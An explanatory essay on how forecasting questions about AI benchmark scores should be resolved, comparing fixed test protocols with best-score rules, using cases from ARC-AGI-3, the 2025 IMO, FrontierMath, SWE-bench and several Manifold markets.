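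A resolver can still check how much a score depends on the model by running the same harness with a much weaker model. If the score collapses, the stronger model must be contributing a lot. A harness with the answer key stored inside it would score 100% with any model, even one that produces random text, so its score would not be evidence of the model's ability. Greenblatt's script had separate prompts for puzzles where the grid changes size and puzzles where it doesn't, so he had clearly built it for ARC, but it contained no solutions.

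Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its trained parameters and architecture, and treat everything else as background conditions. But they also think that when software chains a model's outputs together in complex ways, it seems appropriate to call the result a new model. They give no threshold, so their account doesn't settle every case. PaLM with a chain of thought is clearly still PaLM, but GPT-4o with 8,000 programs and a script to sort them could be called either GPT-4o or a new model. A question writer can avoid the problem by asking about "GPT-4o in any harness" or "GPT-4o answering directly".

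### Gemini 2.5 Pro at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a high-school contest with six problems that require full proofs. After the July 2025 contest, the evaluation group MathArena tested models that were already public on its problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 31.6%.

That first score already involved a lot of elicitation. As Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains, the model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and only the winner went to the graders. MathArena ran this process four times per problem, for a total of 128 solutions.

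Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, then got the same model to solve five of the six problems. In their harness, the model checks its solutions for mistakes and revises them, instead of only choosing among finished ones. They did the same with two other models:

| Model | Best of 32 solutions | With checking and revision |
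|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

Five problems were just enough for a gold medal. A forecast that Gemini 2.5 Pro would reach a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems would have been wrong by MathArena's score but right under the best-score rule. A forecast that some AI model would reach gold would have been right either way, since Google and OpenAI had both announced experimental models that solved the same five problems.

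The three models may have scored the same because the exam had no problems of intermediate difficulty, so their identical results don't necessarily show that the harness erased the differences between them and that the score is due to the harness. Epoch AI cites difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who gave the five solved problems between 5 and 25 points and the sixth 50. Any system that could solve problems rated up to 25 but not one rated 50 would have solved exactly five. The models may still differ a good deal on problems rated between 25 and 50.

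Huang and Yang also built their harness after the problems were public. A resolver who accepts such a result should check that the prompts contain no hints about particular problems, and should prefer models released before the contest, because they cannot have been trained on the solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 were released before the contest, but GPT-5 was not.

### Why safety assessors look for the ceiling

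People who assess dangerous abilities have less reason to care whether a success comes from the model or the harness. If a developer tests a model with a weak prompt, decides that it can't help anyone make a pathogen and publishes its weights, nobody can recall the model when someone finds a better prompt. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the reliability threshold should depend on the ability, since even a single success may be a concern for some harmful ones. Greenblatt wants benchmarks to allow expensive methods because a method that costs ten times as much as human labor today will probably cost far less within a few years, so seeing it succeed now gives people time to prepare.

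## The case for a fixed test protocol

Under the fixed-protocol rule, the Heron forecast resolves on the 57% that the independent tester measured. The company's 62% doesn't count, and neither do the higher scores from the student and the start-up.

Supporters of a fixed protocol accept a less complete picture of what a model can do in exchange for comparable scores. If a tester gives every model the same prompt, harness and budget, a difference between two scores should come from the models. If the procedure stays the same for years, a 2026 model can also be compared with a 2028 model. The resolver only has to look up one number, and forecasters don't have to guess how many people will look for better prompts.

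### A market with one permitted prompt

The Manifold market on whether GPT-5 could solve A::B puzzles, the symbol puzzles from Taelin's $10,000 challenge, used a simple protocol. GPT-5 had to use Taelin's original prompt, and only the last line, which contains the puzzle, could change. The puzzles had to have at least 20 symbols, and GPT-5 was not allowed to write a program to solve them.

These conditions excluded the long, specially written prompts that had succeeded in Taelin's challenge. They also excluded a milder change by one trader, who renamed the symbols A, B, C and D and added a few instructions. GPT-4 then made only one mistake on the example puzzle.

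The restriction fits the claim the market was based on. Taelin had told people to "just show them this prompt", which he thought most children could follow. A prompt that explains the puzzle better than his would therefore test a different claim. In January 2025, traders put the chance of a Yes at 78%.

Fixing the prompt still left a lot to the creator's judgment. GPT-5 had to solve the puzzles with "good consistency", but the creator set no number of puzzles, no pass mark and no limit on how long the model could reason. The creator also planned to resolve the market as N/A if GPT-5 came with a code interpreter that nobody could turn off. Any protocol can become unusable when models change. For example, a test that requires answers without reasoning can't include Claude Fable 5.2.

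### Why ARC Prize uses a minimal harness

ARC Prize applies the same idea to a much larger test. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, rules or goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things.

If a typical first-time human player completes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, capped at 115%. When the person needs 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level counts as zero, and later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that finishes only the first three levels, with twice as many actions as a person, scores 25% × (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 10%. The benchmark score is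 the average over all games.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and 55 private games for a contest. Scores from different sets aren't directly comparable, because the games differ in difficulty. The benchmark's technical report, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the public games as the easier ones. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes them as harder than the semi-private games, but Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 all scored higher on the public games.

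Under the policy, every test-taker, human or AI, should follow the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy. By default, ARC Prize gives models no web search and no way to run code. It runs each test once and caps the cost at $10,000. The original harness sent each grid to the model as text, with a short prompt to play and win, and included the model's visible replies in later turns.

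ARC Prize uses such a bare setup mainly because a harness can contain a lot of its designer's knowledge. To demonstrate this, the foundation published a harness that gets a perfect score on the public games by replaying human moves, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* report. A harness without stored solutions can still include strategies that work only in these games, and the score then partly measures how well a person understood them. People who came to ARC Prize's testing center solved the games without a briefing or tools. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, argued at the launch that a truly general AI shouldn't need special help with them either, as reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

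ARC Prize also hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tried these harnesses on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of TR87 and 0% on BP35. Without the harness, it scored 0% on both. ARC Prize concluded that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, and The Decoder described the 97.1% as a score on a known game.

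But neither TR87 nor BP35 was one of the three games the harnesses were designed for. The 97.1% therefore looks like a success on a new game, and the two results suggest that the harness carried over to some new games but not others. That is still a reason to exclude outside harnesses from comparisons between models, but it is weaker support for the claim that harnesses help only on games their designers have seen.

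### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

ARC Prize soon changed the protocol. On June 1, its thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced a new record of 1.5% and a new system prompt. GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only the name of an action, so they kept no notes from one turn to the next. The new prompt explicitly invited models to include notes for later turns. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already tested, because it expected this to cost about $40,000. Scores from before and after the change therefore come from different prompts, and the old prompt probably hurt the GPT and Gemini models most.

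OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in official testing on the semi-private games. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, the highest official result as of July 24, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On July 29, OpenAI argued that the official harness had kept Sol from scoring higher.

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders describe two ways Sol lost information during a game. Like other reasoning models, Sol produces private reasoning before it replies. The official harness kept Sol's moves and visible notes but discarded the private reasoning after every action. Suppose Sol worked out over 20 moves that two blocks always move in opposite directions. If it didn't write this in a visible note, it had to work it out again on move 21. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning, so Sol could continue from it.

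The official harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, that limit allows only about 40 grids. OpenAI replaced this deletion with compaction, in which the model summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens.

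The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. However, OpenAI's figure comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *VISTA*, from ARC Prize's published results, that Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games in the official harness. On those games, Sol with OpenAI's two settings therefore still scored slightly lower than Opus 5 without them.

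Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. The Decoder reports that he still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general API settings fair if every customer could use them. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but found this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

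In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. It explained that the Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the tools its developer designed for it. These tools are each company's own features for managing a conversation, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores on the semi-private games as 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize promised to report results from both harnesses from then on.

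The announcement contains no new score for Sol. In October, Han and colleagues still used 13.3% as Sol's official result on the public games, so ARC Prize does not seem to have rescored it. Sol's official semi-private score appears to have stayed at 7.8%, although ARC Prize now offers later models the kind of harness OpenAI had asked for.

### Did the minimal harness mismeasure the models?

OpenAI argues that a test should match how people use a model. Sol's training and its use in ChatGPT both involve retained reasoning and compaction, so a harness without them puts it in an unfamiliar situation. ARC Prize replies that a general system should cope with a minimal interface, especially one that lets it write notes.

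An experiment on a different company's model shows how much such settings can matter. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games and changed ARC Prize's harness one part at a time. The top row is close to the Standard harness, and the bottom row is the Provider Adapter:

| Old turns | Prompt invites notes | Private reasoning kept | Average score |
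|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Yes | No | 9.2% |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 63.1% |
| Summarized | No | No | 36.3% |
| Summarized | No | Yes | 71.8% |

Summarizing old turns instead of deleting them accounts for most of the improvement here, even without the private reasoning. But Lencevicius chose games with a large known gap between the harnesses and counted only one run per game and setup. On one game, two runs with the Standard setup scored 58% and 18%. The 36.3% in the third row would have been 49.7% if he had counted an earlier run of that game. The results are fairly convincing evidence of a large overall difference, but not of exactly how much each part contributed.

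A separate test by Lencevicius helps explain why deleting old turns hurts performance so much. He gave a small OpenAI model a fact early in a long task and asked for it later, with ten possible answers. After the harness deleted the fact, the model succeeded in all 200 attempts when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 when it couldn't, about as often as by guessing. Much of what a player needs to know in ARC-AGI-3 has to be inferred from earlier moves, and the current grid may not show it.

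For Sol, the format of the grids mattered too. When Han and colleagues replaced the text grids in the official harness with images, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 47.3%. This counts against a claim in the *ARC-AGI-3* report that the format of the grids wasn't limiting frontier models. Further changes, including compaction, notes and access to every earlier image, raised the score to 99.0%. In that finished harness, though, Sol did about as well with text grids as with images, so the benefit of images depends on what else the harness provides.

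Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which supports ARC Prize's argument. A strong enough model can evidently play many of these games with only its visible notes. But the comparison with people is less equal than ARC Prize suggests, because a person who pauses between moves still remembers what they were thinking, while a model in the Standard harness keeps only what it wrote in its reply.

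The 7.8% score correctly resolves a forecast about the Standard harness, even though OpenAI is right that it was a poor estimate of what Sol could do with ordinary API features. Someone who predicted 8% under that protocol made an excellent forecast. The score would be misleading only if someone presented it as the limit of Sol's ability.

The larger problem for the fixed-protocol rule concerns comparisons. Using one harness e* for models m and n is most informative if the gap S(m, e*) − S(n, e*) would be similar in other sensible harnesses. On the public games, it wasn't:

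| Harness | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, with text grids | 40.7% | 13.3% | 27.4 points |
| VISTA, with images and a full visual memory | 100.0% | 99.0% | 1.0 point |

The gap had to shrink somewhat, because neither model can score more than 100%. Still, a forecaster who read the official gap as a general difference in ability would have badly overestimated Opus 5's advantage in other harnesses. The official harness did rank the two models in the same order as VISTA did.

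### Two Manifold markets on reaching 50%

Traders were already betting on Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* before the dispute over Sol. Its creator relied on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard, so resolving it seemed mechanical. In June 2026, traders gave a 15% chance that a model would reach 50% before July and a 52% chance that one would before January 2027.

In April, however, ARC Prize had changed the scoring. It replaced the second-best of ten human players with the median player as the baseline for each level. It also raised the maximum for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very efficient level could make up for a poor one. The old scoring was strict. A trader in another market had finished a game in 469 actions, against a baseline of 577, but scored only 76.6% because he was slower than the baseline on a couple of levels.

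The scoring change annoyed the market's creator, because people had traded on the leaderboard's original meaning. The creator wanted to keep the old scoring, but calculating it requires private-game results that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The creator therefore adopted the new scoring, which raised scores by about half a point.

Small changes reordered the models when all the scores were tiny. At the launch, The Decoder listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 third with 0.25%. The April report puts Opus 4.6 first with 0.50% and Gemini second with 0.40%. The new scoring probably doesn't fully explain the changes, since it should have raised scores, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. A market on which lab led at the launch could still have resolved either way, depending on which version of the table the resolver used.

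The companion market, Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, used the same leaderboard, but its creator soon had doubts about outside harnesses after a blog post by Alexis Fox, whose fairly simple harness had reportedly brought Opus 4.6 to about 80% on the public games. On April 14 the creator leaned towards excluding such results and asked traders what they thought. A day later the creator explained that accepting them would turn the question into which lab submits a harness for verification first, when the market was meant to be won by a relatively "plain" language model.

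Traders disagreed about whether this was workable. One thought that nobody could define a harness objectively and that the lab behind the underlying model should win. Another wanted to leave every such decision to ARC Prize, believing it would have good reasons if it ever verified a specialized system. A third suggested choosing the lab whose successful model had come out first, so that the order of testing wouldn't matter, but thought a ban on outside harnesses might be simpler.

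GPT-6 Astra's results made most of these distinctions irrelevant. It appears to have been the first model to score above 50% in ARC Prize's tests on the semi-private games, and it passed that mark in both harnesses. By the markets' criteria, the answers would be September 2026 and OpenAI. The half-point change in scoring doesn't affect those answers. Neither does OpenAI's complaint about Sol, which reached only 38.3% with the two settings, even on the public games.

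A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limits it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Astra's best runs cost about $26,000 in the Standard harness and $19,000 in the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize announced the scores as official results, so a resolver could reasonably accept them. A resolver who insisted on the cost limit might instead wait for a cheaper model, perhaps from another lab. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.46% on October 13, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, but it too would have to meet the limit.

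A third market, Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, depended even more on definitions. It resolves Yes if the benchmark's creator, ARC Prize, decides that a model has matched or beaten the human baseline during 2026. In May traders put the chance at 16%. Some took the baseline to be a score of 100%, which Astra's 99.9% just misses. But ARC Prize announced that Astra had surpassed the human baseline, because it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 removed the ambiguity in November by scoring 100.00%.

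### If outside harnesses count

The best-score rule probably changes the winner of the market on labs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent by Fox and colleagues at 50.2% on the public games, dated March 13, 2026. If that entry used Opus 4.6, as the result in Fox's blog post did, Anthropic reached 50% about six months before OpenAI did under the official protocol. The score is only 0.2 points above the threshold, so April's half-point change in scoring could determine whether it counts.

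These results differ from Astra's in more than the harness, because community scores for ARC-AGI-3 are self-reported and come from the public games. If a resolver accepts any harness but requires a verified score on the semi-private games, OpenAI still wins.

A resolver who accepts public scores also needs a way to exclude harnesses that play in place of the model. In April, ARC Prize added its own "Human Intelligence Harness" to the list with a score of 95.3%. This harness replays what people did, so its score should not be credited to any AI lab.

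Prime Agent is a harder case because its developers didn't build it for ARC-AGI-3. It is a general coding harness that lets a model run Python, save information outside its conversation and start copies of itself to work on parts of a task. Prime Intellect reports in *Prime Agent* that it changed only the task prompt for the benchmark. With Opus 5, the harness scored 95.0%, 95.2% and 95.5% in three runs on the public games.

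*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as an increase from 30% to 95.5%. The 30% matches Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games. Its official score on the public games was 40.7%, so the like-for-like gain is about 55 points instead of 65, which is still very large. *Continual-ARC* (2026) reports that another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also improved, solving 25.8% of a series of ARC-AGI-3 levels alone and 65.8% in the Prime Agent harness. Deleting what the harness had saved did not change the 65.8%, so the benefit came from how the model played while using the harness, not from stored lessons.

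Karten and colleagues argue that a model should fail a test only because the task is too hard for it, not because the harness lost information or stopped too early. If Prime Agent were the only outside harness that counted, Anthropic would again have reached 50% before OpenAI, in August instead of September.

Other choices favor OpenAI. An agent called Retrodict, using GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 99.9% on the public games on July 19, and its developer also describes it as general. If a resolver accepted Retrodict and Prime Agent but none of the earlier entries, OpenAI would win. The lab market's creator was therefore right to expect that allowing outside harnesses would turn the question into a contest over which harnesses qualify and who submits first.

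### What a protocol has to specify

A model can have several scores in the Standard harness, one for each reasoning setting. Astra scored 62.7% at its highest setting, 38.6% at medium and 17.5% at low. With reasoning turned off it scored 35.2%, more than at the low setting. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on these games only at the high setting, because it had little time before the release. A forecast about either model therefore needs to specify a reasoning setting, or a rule that the highest published setting counts.

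The criteria should also name the set of games, the scoring version and the number of runs. ARC Prize's single run is cheap and simple, but a score close to the threshold can then depend on luck. Averaging over 55 games removes much of that luck. If every game varied as much as the one on which Lencevicius got 58% and 18%, the average would have a standard error of about 4 points. An error of that size in Astra's 62.7% wouldn't change the outcome of a forecast with a 50% threshold, but it could easily change the outcome of one with a 60% threshold.

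Question writers can specify the exact software version, because ARC Prize publishes its harness code with a record of every change. Lencevicius, for instance, names the September 21 version he used. But only ARC Prize can run an old version on the semi-private games, and it has already declined to retest models because of the cost. A question that requires the original protocol may therefore get no score, while one that uses "the current official protocol" will get a score, but perhaps from a test that forecasters had not seen when they made their predictions.

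The criteria therefore need a fallback. For example, they could use the original harness as long as ARC Prize reports it, then its closest labeled successor, and annul the question if no such score appears by the deadline. Under this rule, a question about Astra with a threshold of 70% would have correctly resolved No based on the Standard harness, the successor to the original, even though Astra scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

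Comparisons over many years may be harder to preserve than comparisons between models. In March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By mid-November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. An unchanged protocol could still track smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 2.82%, but it can record almost no further progress by the top models.

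## The case for counting later methods within limits

In the Heron example, the limited best-score rule counts the student's 71%, which cost $3 per problem, but not the start-up's 83%, which cost $90. People who favor limits accept that a better prompt can reveal what a model could do all along. But they doubt that a result means much if it takes 200 attempts per problem, at a price few users would pay.

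The most detailed version of this rule comes from a survey by the website AI Digest. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people predicted the best scores AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025, along with AI companies' revenues and a few other measures. The survey was open from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025. Manifold ran markets on the same questions and let AI Digest decide how they resolved. Eli Lifland was in charge of resolution, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

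### Fairness and cost

The rule appears in full in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* An AI system may use any tools, harness or other elicitation, as long as it meets a fairness condition and a cost condition.

Under the fairness condition, the system must have no systematic unfair advantage over the people it is compared with. The rule's two examples are a system that can submit several answers for automatic grading when people can't, and one that has internet access when people don't. Readers usually compare a benchmark score with a human score, and that comparison is of little use if the model had fifty tries and the person had one.

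The cost condition requires that the computing for a task cost no more than the wages of a person who could do it equally well. It is meant to count only systems that someone might realistically use. It also limits the number of attempts without setting a separate cap for each benchmark. A problem that would take a mathematician three days allows far more computing than a bug that an engineer could fix in ten minutes.

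On her blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra applies a similar budget to her predictions for 2026. She thinks the exact figure usually doesn't matter, because AI tends either to fail at any realistic budget or to succeed far more cheaply than a person. The reasoning model o3, which OpenAI announced while the AI Digest survey was open, was an exception.

### When the best of many attempts is fair

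AI Digest accepted pass@k scores on RE-Bench but not on SWE-bench Verified or FrontierMath. RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, consists of seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as making a program run faster. The starting code scores 0 and an engineer's reference solution scores 1. At the end of 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 0.61, counting only the best of 128 separate half-hour attempts at each task.

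Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7 ...* explains that people who take RE-Bench can see the scoring measure too. Someone trying to speed up a program can time ten versions and submit the fastest. A mathematician with ten different answers to a FrontierMath problem has no such measurement to choose by and has to commit to one.

SWE-bench Verified is like FrontierMath in this respect. It grades a repair with unit tests, short programs that check whether the code now works. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st ...* excludes pass@k because a working engineer generally doesn't have those tests while fixing the problem.

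Pass@k is fair when the person doing the task could use the same check to pick the best attempt. Greenblatt's ARC-AGI script met that standard because it chose programs by testing them on the solved examples included with every puzzle.

The 128 attempts also had to meet the cost condition. AI Digest accepted the result because it estimated that they cost $1,300, while a median expert reached 0.66 in eight hours for about $1,500. An older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 0.39 for $1,500, and might have failed the condition because the expert scored higher for about the same cost.

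### The 71.7% that did not count

OpenAI reported that o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Binksmith and colleagues did not count this score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts.

They may have misread how OpenAI calculated the score. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) says that all models had "5 tries to generate a candidate patch" (a proposed repair) and that a model got the problem wrong if it failed after five attempts, which does sound like pass@5.

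But OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* uses the same words about the five tries and also explains the calculation. The model had five tries to produce any patch at all, and OpenAI scored each problem by the share of non-empty patches that passed the tests. If a model produces one empty patch and four real ones, three of which pass, pass@5 gives it full credit for the problem, while OpenAI's method gives it 75%. OpenAI justified this choice as AI Digest did, by pointing out that a real engineer doesn't know the tests ahead of time.

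The system card makes it fairly likely that OpenAI scored o3 in the same way, but doesn't prove it, because the card covers o3-mini and some earlier models, not o3. If OpenAI did, the 71.7% met the fairness condition.

The exclusion didn't change the final result, because the best score by the end of 2025 was 80.9%, but it may have affected the forecasts. In a review of the survey, Epoch AI lists 71.7% as the best score after the o3 announcement, and notes that some respondents started from about 72% and others from 55%. The median forecast of 88% was too high. OpenAI published both descriptions of its method after the survey closed, so respondents couldn't have used them to work out whether the 71.7% counted.

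### Estimating o3's score at human cost

OpenAI also announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. It showed a second score of about 8% and did not say what either had cost to produce.

A trader on Manifold, Eric Neyman, asked Lifland how he would resolve the question if 2024 were the deadline. Lifland replied that he would first ask Epoch AI and OpenAI for more information. Without it, he would estimate the highest score o3 could reach for no more than a person would charge. He guessed these costs per problem:

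| | To solve 8% | To solve 25% |
|---|---|---|
| o3, first guess | $20 | $10,000 |
| o3, revised guess | $7 | $1,200 |
| People | $200 | $1,000 |

The human figures represent roughly four hours and three days of a graduate student's time. On either guess, o3 is cheaper than a person at 8% and more expensive at 25%, so the two costs are equal somewhere in between.

Lifland assumed that the score rises evenly with the logarithm of the cost, so that each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points. Let x be the fraction of the way from 8% to 25%. With the first guess, the costs are equal when

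20 × 500ˣ = 200 × 5ˣ,

which gives x = 0.5 and a score of about 16%. With the revised guess, they are equal when

7 × 171ˣ = 200 × 5ˣ,

which gives x ≈ 0.95 and a score of about 24%.

The revision came mostly from one social-media post. An Epoch AI employee had indicated that OpenAI spent about as much on FrontierMath as on ARC-AGI, where the expensive run cost roughly $3,500 per puzzle and $350,000 in total. Lifland first took this to mean a similar cost per problem, then decided it probably meant a similar total cost. A total of $350,000 for about 300 problems is about $1,200 per problem. His new reading moved o3 from the market's 10–20% range to its 20–30% range.

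AI Digest entered the score as 24 with an asterisk and called it unconfirmed. The calculation is a reasonable way to apply the cost condition when OpenAI hasn't published its costs. But as far as anyone knows, it never ran o3 at that budget, so the 24% is an estimate of what such a run would have scored.

Ordinary users couldn't have obtained that result either. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent independent test says try 10* (2025) reports that the released version scored about 10% in Epoch AI's test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains that the released model offered less computing per question than the preview and that OpenAI had tuned it further for chat and other products. In the notation of the four rules, both m and e had changed.

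### How much would a person cost?

Small errors in the wage don't change Lifland's result much. If people cost half as much as he assumed, o3's score falls from 24% to 21%. If they cost a quarter more, o3's full score of 25% fits within the limit.

However, his human figures may have been much further off than that. When AI Digest wrote the rule, it described human performance on FrontierMath using only leading mathematicians' opinions about how hard the problems were, and no group of people had a score. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition that Epoch AI later held at MIT. Eight teams of four or five people, mostly strong mathematics students and subject experts, had 4.5 hours to solve 23 of the questions. The average team solved 19%.

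That is roughly one hour of one person's time per question, or $50 at the hourly rate Lifland used. Under his assumptions, a score of 19% costs about $570 per question. If people cost a tenth of what he assumed, the same calculation gives o3 only about 13%. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI chose questions that suited the participants' knowledge, but it shows that o3's score can depend heavily on which people the resolver has in mind.

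The human score is also uncertain. It rises from 19% to 35% if a question counts as solved when any of the eight teams got it, a measure Epoch AI compares to pass@8 and considers too generous to the humans. When Epoch AI adjusted for the difficulty of the full benchmark, the two scores became 30% and 52%. The teams could also search the web and write code, so a model with the same tools would have no unfair advantage over them.

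### The dispute over o3-mini's 32%

On January 31, 2025, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's statement that the model solved 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when it used a Python tool. OpenAI got that score with its own harness. Epoch AI ran o3-mini in a simpler one and got 11%.

The Manifold market *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved that same day. It accepted any fully automated method and any credible report, including a blog post, and had no cost limit, so OpenAI's 32% clearly met its criteria.

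The highest range in the market based on the AI Digest survey was 30–100%, which turned out to be too broad because AI improved faster than expected. While that market was still trading, Manifold opened a second one with the same title, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, and narrower ranges. Manifold later resolved the first market to its highest range before the deadline. In the second market, a trader named bens asked why the first had already resolved. Another trader, Bayesian, defended the decision but conceded that Manifold would probably have to reverse it if AI Digest rejected the 32% score.

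Bens thought that nobody should accept AI companies' internal results because the companies had too strong an incentive to exaggerate. He also argued that a score is meaningful only when compared with other scores from the same test conditions. As an example, he said nobody would compare his score on the SAT, the American college admission test, with other people's if he had unlimited time and internet access, kept the best of ten results and got credit for any question where one of his two circled answers was right.

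Bayesian replied that keeping the best of ten results would be malpractice, but that OpenAI had almost certainly not done this. A harness can let a model make many attempts, compare them and revise its answer without seeing the answer key. Bayesian saw the result as the score of an AI system that included o3-mini. The systems that reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad had also used elaborate harnesses, and people didn't call those results meaningless.

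The SAT example combines practices that the AI Digest rule treats differently. Keeping the best result and circling two answers both rely on the answer key, so the fairness condition excludes them. The rule allows extra time as long as the computing costs less than a person would. Bens demands identical conditions, which is an argument for a fixed protocol, but this market didn't use one.

He was right that such scores can mislead, though. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recalls that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, expected o3 to "crush the IMO" because it had scored 25% on FrontierMath. Its author later concluded that they had both read too much into the score.

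Cost was the more serious obstacle, though neither trader said much about it. If OpenAI's statement is accurate, the 32% was a first-attempt score and met the fairness condition. But Bayesian suggested that a company's harness might use 10,000 times as much computing as a single run. Even if a single run cost 10 cents per problem, the harness would cost $1,000 per problem, which is what Lifland thought a person would charge to reach 25%. OpenAI hadn't published the cost, so nobody could check whether the score was within the limit.

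Bayesian faced the same problem as the creator of the Manifold market *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark ...*, which was about whichever AI held the record at the end of 2025. In November, Bayesian was unsure whether the record meant Epoch AI's own result or the highest score anyone had reported, and planned to have an uninvolved person decide between them if they differed.

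### The final results

By the end of the year, it no longer mattered whether the 32% counted, because AI Digest resolved FrontierMath at 40.7%. The median forecast had been 40%, and the estimate from 22 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* had been 42.4%.

| Benchmark | Was pass@k allowed? | Median forecast | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
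| RE-Bench | Yes | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | No | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was a little less accurate than it looks. Epoch AI points out that respondents who answered after the o3 announcement started from OpenAI's own score of 24%, while the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI's test, which often gives lower results. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. Someone who expected a gain of 16 points over OpenAI's score was right about the final score but underestimated the gain on Epoch AI's tests, which was 22 points.

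In this case, the limited best-score rule gave the same answer as a fixed protocol. Companies and outsiders could submit scores from better harnesses, but the score that counted came from Epoch AI's standard test.

### Greenblatt's market and falling prices

Greenblatt wanted benchmarks to permit expensive methods, but he set a cost limit in his Manifold question about when AI would reach 85% on ARC-AGI's public puzzles. The limit was roughly $10,000 for the whole run, in line with ARC Prize's own. He admitted he didn't know how to apply it to private models with no published price.

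In December 2024, o3 passed 85%, but only in its expensive setting, which cost about $350,000 for 100 puzzles by Lifland's figures. Its cheaper setting reached 83%, according to one trader. Because of Greenblatt's cost limit, the option for January 1, 2025, resolved No. A limit in dollars was easier to apply here than one based on wages. The expensive setting cost about 35 times the limit, so even a very rough estimate was enough to show that it was over.

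Traders gave a 91% chance that AI would reach the mark by the start of 2026. They may have been counting on lower prices as well as better models, but falling prices create a problem for any limit set in dollars. Suppose the price of running Heron drops by 95% before the deadline. The start-up's method would then cost $4.50 per problem instead of $90, under the $5 limit, and its 83% might count even though nobody had run the model again.

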